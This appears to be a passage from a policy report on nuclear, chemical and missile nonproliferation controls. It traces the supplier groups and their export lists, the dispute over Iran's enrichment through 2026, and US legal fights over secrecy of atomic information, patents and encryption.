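After its meeting of 20–21 September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Strulak (1993), a Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, blames commercial interest and says some suppliers did not want to go beyond the conditions they had accepted in 1977. Stewart, drawing on archives, puts more weight on France's opposition to full-scope safeguards, its fear of offending developing countries, and the change of US president. Jimmy Carter's administration cared mainly about reprocessing and moved that debate to a separate international study. The two explanations are compatible, and both authors reject the idea that the Cold War was the main obstacle.

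Individual governments kept applying the guidelines during those years, and the Zangger Committee added equipment for centrifuge enrichment to its own list. But the committee's authority came from the treaty's phrase about specially designed equipment, so it could not properly list goods with ordinary uses, such as those Pakistan was buying.

In 1974 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, gave his country centrifuge designs from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned home the next year to run the enrichment programme and bought parts from Urenco's suppliers in Europe. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices that control the speed of motors and are common in lifts. Those that run at high frequency can also drive centrifuges. No control list covered these inverters, and a British official said the choice was between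 treating every sale as suspicious, which would hurt exporters, and trusting the buyer's stated purpose.

In late 1978 Britain decided to license inverters and asked five other countries that made them to do the same. It then approached others that might be able to make them. Some governments tightened their rules, but Stewart finds that progress was slow and uneven. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. As Stewart argues, the group might well have agreed on common controls earlier if it had kept meeting, though probably too late to stop those first machines.

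### Iraq, the dual-use list and the Additional Protocol

Unlike India and Pakistan, Iraq belonged to the treaty, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme there. Iraq had bought uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to build equipment that was on the trigger list, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, which does not name the country. Controlling finished centrifuges achieves little if a buyer can import the tools and metals to make them.

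At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the group adopted a second list, of about 65 dual-use items. Suppliers agreed not to export them for a nuclear explosive programme or an unsafeguarded plant, or where the risk of diversion was unacceptable. Ordinary industry can still buy these goods, so the control depends on judgements about the buyer. At the same meeting, the members finally made full-scope safeguards a condition of new supply. France, which was about to join the treaty, had dropped its objection.

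Iraq's programme provided the political push, but Britain had already known about the inverters for about fifteen years, and the suppliers had discussed such "grey areas" in the 1970s. It took a war, the end of the Cold War and a change of policy in Paris for them to act together.

Iraq had also exposed a weakness in safeguards. Before 1991, inspectors focused on the material a state had declared, and Iraq carried out forbidden work close to buildings they were visiting. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with a model *Additional Protocol*, which each state can choose to sign. Signatories report on uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, exports of trigger-list equipment, and enrichment research even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can ask to visit other locations, generally at 24 hours' notice, and can take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium.

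The Additional Protocol therefore extends far upstream, to factories and laboratories that may never handle uranium, although it exempts theoretical and basic scientific research. It requires states to provide information and access but prohibits nothing. Most states have brought one into force, but the treaty does not oblige them to, and a state can sign one without ratifying it, as Iran did in 2003. Iran applied its protocol voluntarily until 2006, and again from 2016 to 2021 under an agreement with other governments.

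### The Khan network and the sale of enrichment plants

Khan was a buyer in the 1970s, but his network later supplied centrifuge designs or equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 American and allied officials had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where they found centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. The controls were based on the assumption that the dangerous exporters were a few industrial states, but the network could order parts from workshops in countries with weak export laws.

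In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to have export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also extended its rules to unlisted goods that year. According to its timeline, members agreed that national law should require a licence for any item that may be intended for a nuclear explosive activity.

President George W. Bush proposed going further, by denying enrichment and reprocessing equipment to every country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. This would have frozen the division between countries that enrich and countries that do not, and several governments that might want plants objected. After seven years of argument, the group agreed in 2011 that a buyer should belong to the treaty, be in good standing with the IAEA, have full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force, and meet standards on export control and physical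 security. Brazil and Argentina, which had not accepted the protocol, obtained a clause that for now allows a regional inspection arrangement instead. Sellers should also, as far as practicable, supply enrichment plants as sealed units that the buyer cannot copy, which extends the long-standing secrecy of centrifuge designs.

Controls outside a treaty can also loosen. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose test had led to the group's creation, from its full-scope safeguards condition, although India remained outside the treaty. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes the group as a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcement. Its members decide by consensus, which has let China block India's application to join. Strulak recorded complaints from developing countries that the group was a cartel that discriminated against them and extended obligations beyond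 the treaty they had signed.

| Failure or gap | Control that followed | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty left specially designed equipment undefined | Zangger Committee's trigger list, 1974 | Reading of a treaty clause |
| India's test, 1974 | Supplier guidelines, 1977–78 | Outside the treaty |
| Iraq's dual-use purchases | Dual-use list and full-scope condition, 1992 | Outside the treaty |
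| Iraq's undeclared sites | Additional Protocol, 1997 | Optional agreement with the IAEA |
| Khan network | Licences for unlisted goods, 2004; criteria for enrichment sales, 2011 | Outside the treaty |

### Two readings of Article IV

None of these controls forbids a country from enriching uranium with machines it built itself. Iran did so, starting with designs and parts from Khan. The dispute over its programme is the best test of whether governments can prohibit the enabling technology itself.

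Iran bases its argument on the wording of the treaty. Article IV protects "research, production and use" of nuclear energy "without discrimination", which includes producing fuel. The only condition is compliance with Articles I and II, which ban spreading and acquiring weapons. Article III sets terms for selling equipment for "the processing, use or production of special fissionable material" to states without weapons, which would make little sense if those states could not have such plants. It also requires that safeguards not hamper their economic or technological development. On this reading, a state that keeps its plants under inspection and makes no weapon has the same right to enrich as any other.

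The United States has long denied that the treaty contains a right to enrich. Article IV refers to nuclear energy without mentioning any particular technology, so a state could enjoy the benefits of nuclear power with imported fuel. The promise to "facilitate" exchange does not oblige anyone to sell a particular machine. The right also covers only peaceful uses that conform with Article II, and a state that hides nuclear work gives others reason to doubt that it meets either condition. In 1995, members described the right as subject to Article III too, which ties it to safeguards.

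Iran has the stronger textual case on the narrow point that the treaty does not prohibit enrichment. The American reading is more persuasive about what a state may lose by breaking its safeguards obligations, but it does not show that enrichment is unlawful for a state that has kept them. A prohibition therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a binding order of the UN Security Council or the state's own consent. The United Arab Emirates consented in a 2009 agreement with the United States and bought reactors without enriching. North and South Korea both renounced enrichment in 1992, but North Korea later enriched uranium anyway.

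### Iran, from the 2015 limits to late 2026

In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and it imposed sanctions when Iran refused. Iran called the order illegal and kept adding centrifuges. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers limited enrichment instead of halting it. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level. For ten years, it would enrich with only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. It also accepted much closer inspection.

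The breakout condition explains these numbers. The 300 kilograms of gas contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, and one bomb would require about 840 kilograms enriched to 3.67%. If each old centrifuge does 0.9 units of enrichment work a year, the plant would need close to a year to make up the difference, which is the margin American negotiators said they wanted. The 3.67% cap would have done little without the limit on the stock. Critics objected that the restrictions would expire, leaving Iran with its knowledge and the right to expand.

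The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

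Britain, France and Germany then used a clause in the 2015 arrangement that allowed the earlier UN sanctions to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. The sanctions came back in late September 2025, along with the earlier order to suspend enrichment. Iran, Russia and China rejected the step as legally void, so governments now disagree about whether a UN prohibition on Iranian enrichment is in force.

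The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants but left the fate of the uranium uncertain. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%. That is enough for ten weapons by the agency's yardstick if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Turning that stock into bomb-grade uranium would take about 1,200 units of work by the method used above, compared with some 56,000 starting from natural uranium. A small hidden plant could therefore be enough if the material survived and Iran still had working centrifuges.

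Nobody outside Iran can verify the state of its enrichment programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

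The agency also says it cannot rule out that material has gone to other uses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It says this because it lacks access, which does not establish that Iran is making a weapon, and Tehran denies wanting one. Without that access, nobody can calculate how long detection would take. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, but Russia and China can veto new measures there. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the move "an exercise in futility".

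A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again. In June the US and Iran reached an initial deal. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that it called on Tehran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, but left the nuclear talks to continue. Fighting resumed about two weeks later. Press accounts of the proposals since then rely mostly on unnamed sources and conflict with one another. In November, *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed a report that mediators had suggested the old cap of 3.67%.

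Later that month, Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reported that the United States wanted a written guarantee that Iran would not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to discuss the country's stock of uranium enriched to 60% but not to send it abroad. He thought a fair formula on enrichment was possible as part of a wider settlement. After two decades of sanctions, two bombing campaigns and a Security Council order, Iran has not agreed to give up enrichment permanently.

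## Export-control lists and the dual-use trade

Iraq and Pakistan both built weapons programmes partly by buying goods abroad. Governments try to catch such purchases with export-control lists, which cover goods, software and information that nobody may export without a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps the main nuclear lists. Three other supplier groups cover the rest of the trade: the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and advanced civilian goods with military uses. The groups' lists do not bind companies directly. Each member copies its group's list into its own law, and its own officials decide on each sale. Members may add items to the list but by custom do not remove any.

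### One entry taken apart

The first entry in the Australia Group's March 2026 list of chemical equipment covers reaction vessels, the tanks in which chemicals react. It applies to vessels that hold more than 100 litres and less than 20,000, if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of one of eight kinds of material. These include glass, titanium, tantalum, fluorine-rich plastics such as Teflon, and alloys with more than 40% nickel.

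Making nerve agents involves acids that corrode ordinary steel, so the entry covers only reactors with certain linings. It excludes common stainless steel, which contains roughly 10% nickel. The lower size limit excludes laboratory flasks, and the upper one presumably excludes the tanks of bulk chemical plants. But makers of drugs, dyes and pesticides also handle corrosive acids, so the entry also covers a 1,000-litre glass-lined reactor for an aspirin factory.

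Several notes close loopholes in the list. Gaskets and seals do not count, because otherwise a maker could take a vessel off the list by fitting one rubber gasket. An exporter cannot avoid the controls by putting a listed vessel inside a larger unlisted machine if the vessel is the main element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. A whole plant designed to make a warfare agent needs a licence at any scale. But the controls exempt equipment specially designed for civil work such as food processing or water purification, provided its design makes it unsuitable for warfare agents.

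As far as national law allows, the list also controls technology (technical data and assistance) "directly associated" with the vessel. Permission to export the vessel covers the minimum information needed to install, run and repair it, but not the drawings for building another.

The controls exempt three kinds of information. The first is anything in the public domain, meaning that its owner has released it without restricting further circulation, even if copyright still applies. The second is basic scientific research, which the group defines as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not aimed at a specific practical goal. The third is the minimum information a patent application requires. A textbook chapter on corrosion therefore needs no licence, but a consultant's private advice on lining a particular reactor may.

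The Australia Group's chemical equipment list controls software only where an entry mentions it. It covers software for toxic gas monitors, except ordinary off-the-shelf programs sold in shops, but not software for reaction vessels. The missile and Wassenaar lists have a separate software section in every category.

The numbers in such entries result from bargaining. Evans describes a trade-off between broad entries, such as "specially designed for military use", and precise ones. Precise entries let a company see whether its product needs a licence, but officials have to keep revising them, and a very exact entry can amount to a public blueprint. Translation also causes problems. In Russian, the Wassenaar text on unmanned aerial vehicles also covered model aircraft, so the members agreed to add a note excluding them.

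### How officials decide on a licence

Suppose a German firm wants to sell a reactor to an aspirin factory abroad. The firm compares the reactor with the control-list entry and applies to its licensing office, where an officer checks the match and then assesses the buyer. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) are meant to limit the risk that a transfer helps a state or terrorist group develop or acquire chemical or biological weapons. Officials weigh what they know about the buyer and any middlemen, whether the equipment suits the stated use, what weapons work the country is suspected of, and whether the goods might be diverted. A company that only presses bought-in powder into tablets, for example, has no obvious need for a reactor.

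The Australia Group's *Background Paper*, written around 2000, stresses that members refuse an export only when they have a particular concern about diversion. According to *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* (2020), a slide presentation, a member that refuses an export tells the others, and they agree to consult that member before approving an essentially identical sale. Without that rule, a buyer could try one supplier after another.

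Britain's dealings with Syria show how much export licensing depends on judging the buyer. Sodium fluoride is used in toothpaste, but it can also supply the fluorine in sarin. Between 2004 and 2010 British officials licensed several sales of it to Syria for toothpaste. In January 2012, ten months into the Syrian uprising, they licensed the export of more fluorides to a customer who reportedly meant to use them to finish aluminium window frames. The European Union tightened its sanctions that June, and the government revoked the licences in July, before the exporter had shipped anything. Ministers said they had no evidence that the earlier deliveries had been used in weapons.

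Officials review exports of the most dangerous goods under a *presumption of denial*, meaning that they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime apply it to complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever the buyer's purpose. They also apply it to any missile that they judge is meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction. In 2020 the United States relaxed the presumption for large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour by treating them as less sensitive, although the other members had not agreed to change the rule.

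### Goods on no list

A buyer who knows the list can avoid it by ordering a 90-litre vessel, or one lined with a material just outside the definition. A *catch-all control* addresses this by requiring a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or the government has told the exporter, that the item may be for a weapons programme. The Australia Group adopted one in 2002, the first that any supplier group had made public, according to Evans. The missile regime followed in 2003 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Wassenaar's version is narrower and mainly concerns military users in countries under an arms embargo.

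Catch-all controls apply a test of purpose similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention's, and like that test they are weak when the buyer's purpose is hidden. A government that already suspects a buyer can write to every likely supplier, but a front company that nobody suspects can buy unlisted goods as easily as before. An exporter who asks few questions will also learn little about what the goods are for.

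### From CoCom to four clubs

Modern export-control lists descend from an economic blockade of communist countries. In 1950 the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, Italy, Norway and Canada set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep strategic goods from those countries. It worked from the American embassy in Paris and never published its lists, which covered atomic goods, munitions and industrial products. It could also block individual sales, so France needed its approval to sell a listed computer to China.

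The members argued for four decades about how far upstream the controls should reach. Evans reports two positions described by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno. American officials, especially in the 1950s and early 1980s, tended to hold that anything that strengthened the Soviet economy also strengthened the Soviet army. The Europeans, who traded more with the East, wanted to control only what made a direct and significant military contribution. They won cuts to the list in 1954 and 1958, but items such as machine tools stayed on it. In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had evaded the controls to sell the Soviet Union computer-guided milling equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers.

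CoCom closed in March 1994, after its 17 members had begun to plan a successor. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that CoCom's atomic list passed to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996. It has no declared enemy and no control over individual licences. Members exchange information about their sales and aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms. Russia, formerly CoCom's main target, was a founding member, and every decision requires consensus.

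The Australia Group grew out of the Iran-Iraq War. According to its *History*, a United Nations team found in early 1984 that Iraq had obtained at least some of its precursors and materials through legitimate trade. Buyers soon worked around the national controls that followed, so Australia brought together 15 countries in Brussels in June 1985. At first the members had to control only five precursors, and a longer "warning list" was optional until 1991. They added biological agents and equipment soon afterwards. Membership has since grown to 42 countries and the European Union.

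Seven Western governments formed the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, partly because Egypt and Argentina were working together on a long-range missile. Existing nuclear controls covered purpose-built nuclear missiles but not ordinary rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead. The members set the threshold at a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres, which also covers rockets that launch satellites, since these use much the same technology as missiles.

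Evans points out that controls aimed at weapons of mass destruction affect little trade, while the CoCom and Wassenaar lists can cover a significant share of a country's exports.

### Fifty-one chemicals outside the treaty's schedules

The table sorts the 91 chemicals on the Australia Group's precursor list by their place in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

| Place in the treaty's schedules | Chemicals on the group's list | Examples |
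|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 3 | DF, a component of binary sarin weapons |
| Schedule 2 | 25 | Thiodiglycol |
| Schedule 3 | 12 | Triethanolamine, phosphorus trichloride |
| None | 51 | Hydrogen fluoride, sodium cyanide, dimethylamine |

The gap has widened since Alexander Kelle, a specialist in chemical and biological arms control, counted 24 unscheduled chemicals out of 63, a figure Evans cites. Most of the growth came in February 2020, when the group added 22 precursors of Novichok agents. The treaty's members had just put the agents on Schedule 1, but not their precursors. The group's list is not necessarily broader overall, because some schedule entries cover whole families of chemicals, and the schedules also include finished poisons.

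The group leaves out the poisons because its purpose is to stop exports from supplying weapons programmes, and it lists chemicals that such programmes have sought or are suspected of seeking. Many of these chemicals are made in huge amounts or are used early in production, so declaring and inspecting every plant that handles them would be impractical, but customs officers can still check a drum of hydrogen fluoride at the border.

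Countries outside the Australia Group object that it restricts trade that Article XI of the Convention protects. A country that has joined the Convention, declared its plants and admitted inspectors may still need a licence to buy a chemical the treaty does not schedule, under a list it had no part in writing. Critics can also cite Australia's ambassador, who said in August 1992, as negotiators were finishing the Convention, that the group's members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied. Many had expected the group to close once the treaty was in force. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) reports renewed criticism but also describes the group's lists as de facto international standards.

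The suppliers reply that the Convention forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons and obliges them to ensure that transfers serve permitted purposes, which they cannot do without licensing. They also point to a clause in Article XI that requires members to make their trade rules consistent with the treaty's purpose. They add that a licence is permission to trade, and in a 2002 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, they argued that licensing lets legitimate trade grow "unhampered by proliferation fears". The suppliers have the stronger legal argument, since Article XI rules out only restrictions incompatible with the treaty. The complaint about fairness remains, however, because the buyers' governments have no vote.

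### Resolution 1540

Until 2004, states outside the export-control clubs had no general duty to control exports, although the weapons treaties imposed narrower duties. A. Q. Khan's network had exploited this gap. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, making it binding on all UN members.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state to pass laws barring non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires border, export and trans-shipment controls over weapons-related materials. A footnote defines those materials partly as those covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", which brings in the supplier groups' lists without naming any group or requiring states to adopt its list. The Council only called on states to develop national control lists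 where necessary.

Some governments objected more to the method of Security Council Resolution 1540 than to its aim. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted in favour but warned against the Council legislating for the whole world. By its own terms, the resolution does not alter rights under the weapons treaties. It binds every state, but enforcement still varies widely. A committee collects reports on what states have done and helps arrange assistance, but it cannot punish a state with weak controls.

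### The intrusion-software entry

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added spyware tools to their dual-use list. Researchers and journalists had found that governments which spied on dissidents had surveillance software from European companies, and Britain proposed an entry to require licences for such sales. The members defined *intrusion software* as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

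The controls on intrusion software covered the systems and programs for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the intrusion software itself, which would have made anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop an exporter.

Security researchers objected most strongly to the technology control. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes a short program, called an exploit, to prove it, and sends it with an explanation to the browser's maker, perhaps in another country. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A company with engineers in several countries might need licences for its own staff to discuss the flaw. Because public information is usually excluded from the controls, a researcher could post the exploit online for anyone to read without a licence but might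 need one to report it privately to the maker. Companies also sell legitimate tools that test a client's network by breaking into it, and these work in much the same way as hostile ones.

The European Union applied the entry from the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a strict version, requiring licences for every destination except Canada, and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal difficulty. The department shelved its draft, and in 2016 the American government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate, but the members could not agree on the main changes that year.

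In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement narrowed their controls on intrusion software. They exempted ordinary software updates, as well as technology that people exchange to respond to an attack or to report or fix a vulnerability with those responsible for repairing it. They also replaced the broad words "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", which describes how an attacker directs spyware on a victim's device. The United States brought the revised entry into force in March 2022, with an exception for much routine security work.

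The original Wassenaar rule on intrusion software covered techniques that defenders use as well as attackers. An amendment fixed this by specifying the purpose of the exchange and who received the information, but it took four years because every member had to consent. Licensing has also done less against spyware than its supporters hoped. Israel, which is outside Wassenaar but follows its lists, licensed exports of the Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

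### Whether the lists slow weapons programmes

There is no good measure of what the lists prevent, because a government that gives up on a weapon rarely publishes its reasons. In its *Background Paper*, the Australia Group says that licensing raised the cost of chemical weapons, closed some sources and pushed some buyers towards less efficient production methods, but cannot be a complete barrier in the longer term. The group is judging its own work, so this is weak evidence, though its admission of limits is more credible for that reason.

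Individual cases give mixed support for export lists. In 2014 the British government disclosed that British companies had exported hundreds of tonnes of two sarin precursors to Syria in the mid-1980s, and it thought Syria had probably used them to make sarin. Exporting those two chemicals now requires a licence, so Syria could not easily repeat the purchase openly. But the Alcolac shipments reached Iran and Iraq in the late 1980s, after the Australia Group had begun meeting, because the smugglers lied about the destination. Export lists also do not cover domestic sales. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought its chemicals in Japan through front companies.

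The missile controls probably helped to end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. The project relied on European companies for important technology, and their governments tightened controls after 1987. American pressure and Argentina's money troubles also mattered. North Korea, by contrast, copied Soviet Scud missiles and sold its own versions to Iran and Syria. The evidence suggests that lists are most useful against a programme that still depends on companies in member states, and less useful once a country can make the goods itself or buy them from a seller outside the group.

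### Consensus since the invasion of Ukraine

Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block a change to its control lists. Evans notes that even before 2014 some states had vetoed every proposal in a given year to make an unrelated political point. Agreement became much harder after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, since many members now had sanctions against Russia, which is also a member. WorldECR (2024), a trade-control journal, reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia.

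The Wassenaar Arrangement has not expelled Russia, which its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) still lists among 42 members. Its routine work continues, and in December 2025 the members updated entries on lasers and imaging sensors and dropped others, including underwater lights, that they judged to have no military significance. The Australia Group agreed to control a new precursor and now controls automated machines that build DNA or RNA chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500.

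States have struggled to agree on controls for new technologies. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Russia's veto of several additions led a growing number of states and the EU to adopt controls outside the arrangement. EU law complicated this, because changes to the EU list must reflect commitments its members have accepted under the supplier groups or treaties. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the member states confirmed on 23 May 2025 that they had accepted the blocked commitments anyway, and the EU then created a separate series of entries for items such as quantum computers and advanced chips. The EU added more entries in November 2026, mainly for data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment.

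Britain planned similar changes for early December, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). Governments that already agree can adopt these controls faster than Wassenaar's, but companies in other countries remain free to sell. With some exceptions, the EU also bans sales to Russia of everything on its dual-use list, including the items that Russia helped to choose as a Wassenaar member.

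## Controls on know-how and publication

Export-control lists exempt information that is already public, so a ban on publishing requires a separate rule. The weapons treaties contain no such rule, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting some research on AI algorithms. Controls on knowledge are mostly national law, and the United States has the fullest public record of them, partly because several led to court cases.

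### Secret from the moment of creation

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret called *Restricted Data*, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Other American information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning it is secret as soon as it exists. The rule also applies to people who have never worked for the government. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, points out that a private researcher could generate such data and then have no right to possess it.

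Congress had first considered a narrower draft that left basic scientific information free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators found the line hard to draw and controlled both kinds. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the definition almost unchanged but made release easier, because the government now wanted private companies and friendly countries to build power reactors.

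For three decades private parties complied when the government objected. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies studying centrifuge enrichment under government permits stopped when the commission asked them to.

*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, commissioned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works from Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* in *Physics Today*. In February 1979 the editors sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused and said they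 would publish the article anyway, so the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred publication of the article's technical passages. American courts start from a heavy presumption against *prior restraint*, an order that blocks publication before it happens. Warren thought the article fell within a narrow exception that also covers reports of troop movements in wartime. He relied partly on Bethe, who now testified for the government that the design was not in the public literature. He also reasoned that mistakenly refusing a ban "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all," whereas courts could correct a mistaken ban, even though it would seriously infringe a constitutional right.

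This "disparity of risk" argument needs some estimate of how likely the disaster is, since otherwise a large enough catastrophe would justify censoring almost anything. Warren's own findings suggested that publication would have a modest effect. He said the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and skilled scientists, but that it might help a medium-sized country avoid some unworkable approaches.

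The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The defendants asked Warren to reconsider. As the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin summarised it, they argued that the three key concepts were already public. Their evidence included a weapons report that officials had declassified by mistake and left on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren refused, but in September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November.

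Quist knows of no other lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply, and no appeal court ever ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to own a citizen's ideas in this way. The rule is still in force, and in 2001 the Secretary of Energy declared privately developed information about SILEX, a laser enrichment method, to be Restricted Data. No further country claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb until India did in 1998. This is weak evidence that the article did little damage, since nobody knows what would have happened without it.

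### Patent secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect US patent applications and have the patent office impose a secrecy order. The order bars the inventor from publishing the invention, describing it to others or applying for a patent abroad. Each order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can claim compensation, and they risk prison if they disobey. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, mostly on inventions by government agencies and their contractors.

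The orders have worked less well against outsiders. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device, and a group of private inventors in Seattle received another for a voice scrambler. Until shortly before then, governments had done almost all the work in Davida's field, cryptography. Davida and the Seattle group went to the press, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

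### Encryption as a munition

American export law treated encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the key can read them, as a weapon, and the State Department licensed it under the same rules as other arms. The government worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use strong encryption and that American intelligence would no longer be able to read their messages.

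American export controls on encryption worked partly through key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities and a 56-bit key about 65,000 times as many. For much of the 1990s, American firms could easily export software with 40-bit keys, while stronger products needed individual approval. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days, using spare time on his institute's computers. In 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 broke a 56-bit key in under three days.

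Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code (the program as a person writes it), a paper on the mathematics, and instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export any of the three. He sued, and the district court ruled in his favour.

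President Clinton ordered the transfer of export controls on non-military encryption to the Commerce Department (Clinton 1996, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The new rules still required a licence to post source code on the internet where foreigners could download it. They exempted printed code, though officials reserved the right to control print that a machine could easily scan. In 1997 supporters of the email encryption program PGP used the exemption to ship its source code abroad as books, which volunteers in Europe scanned and turned back into a working program.

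In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein, a cryptographer, holding that his source code was protected speech and comparing it to a mathematician's equations. The government argued that code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it also operates a machine. The majority answered that people write source code for other people to read, and that a practical function does not remove its protection. The majority also objected to the licensing procedure because officials had open-ended discretion, applications referred to the President had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court.

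These defects help to explain why Bernstein won where *The Progressive* had lost. In the *Progressive* case, the government had to prove its case to Judge Warren about one article, under a statute about a particular weapon, whereas the encryption rules required every author to seek permission before publishing.

The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the ruling. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed its rules again. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to most non-government customers, generally after a technical review. Anyone could post freely available source code if they emailed the bureau its location. Some restrictions remained, especially for foreign governments and seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism.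 Bernstein complained that the new rules still burdened him, but a judge dismissed the case in 2003. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) describes a government strategy of loosening the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down.

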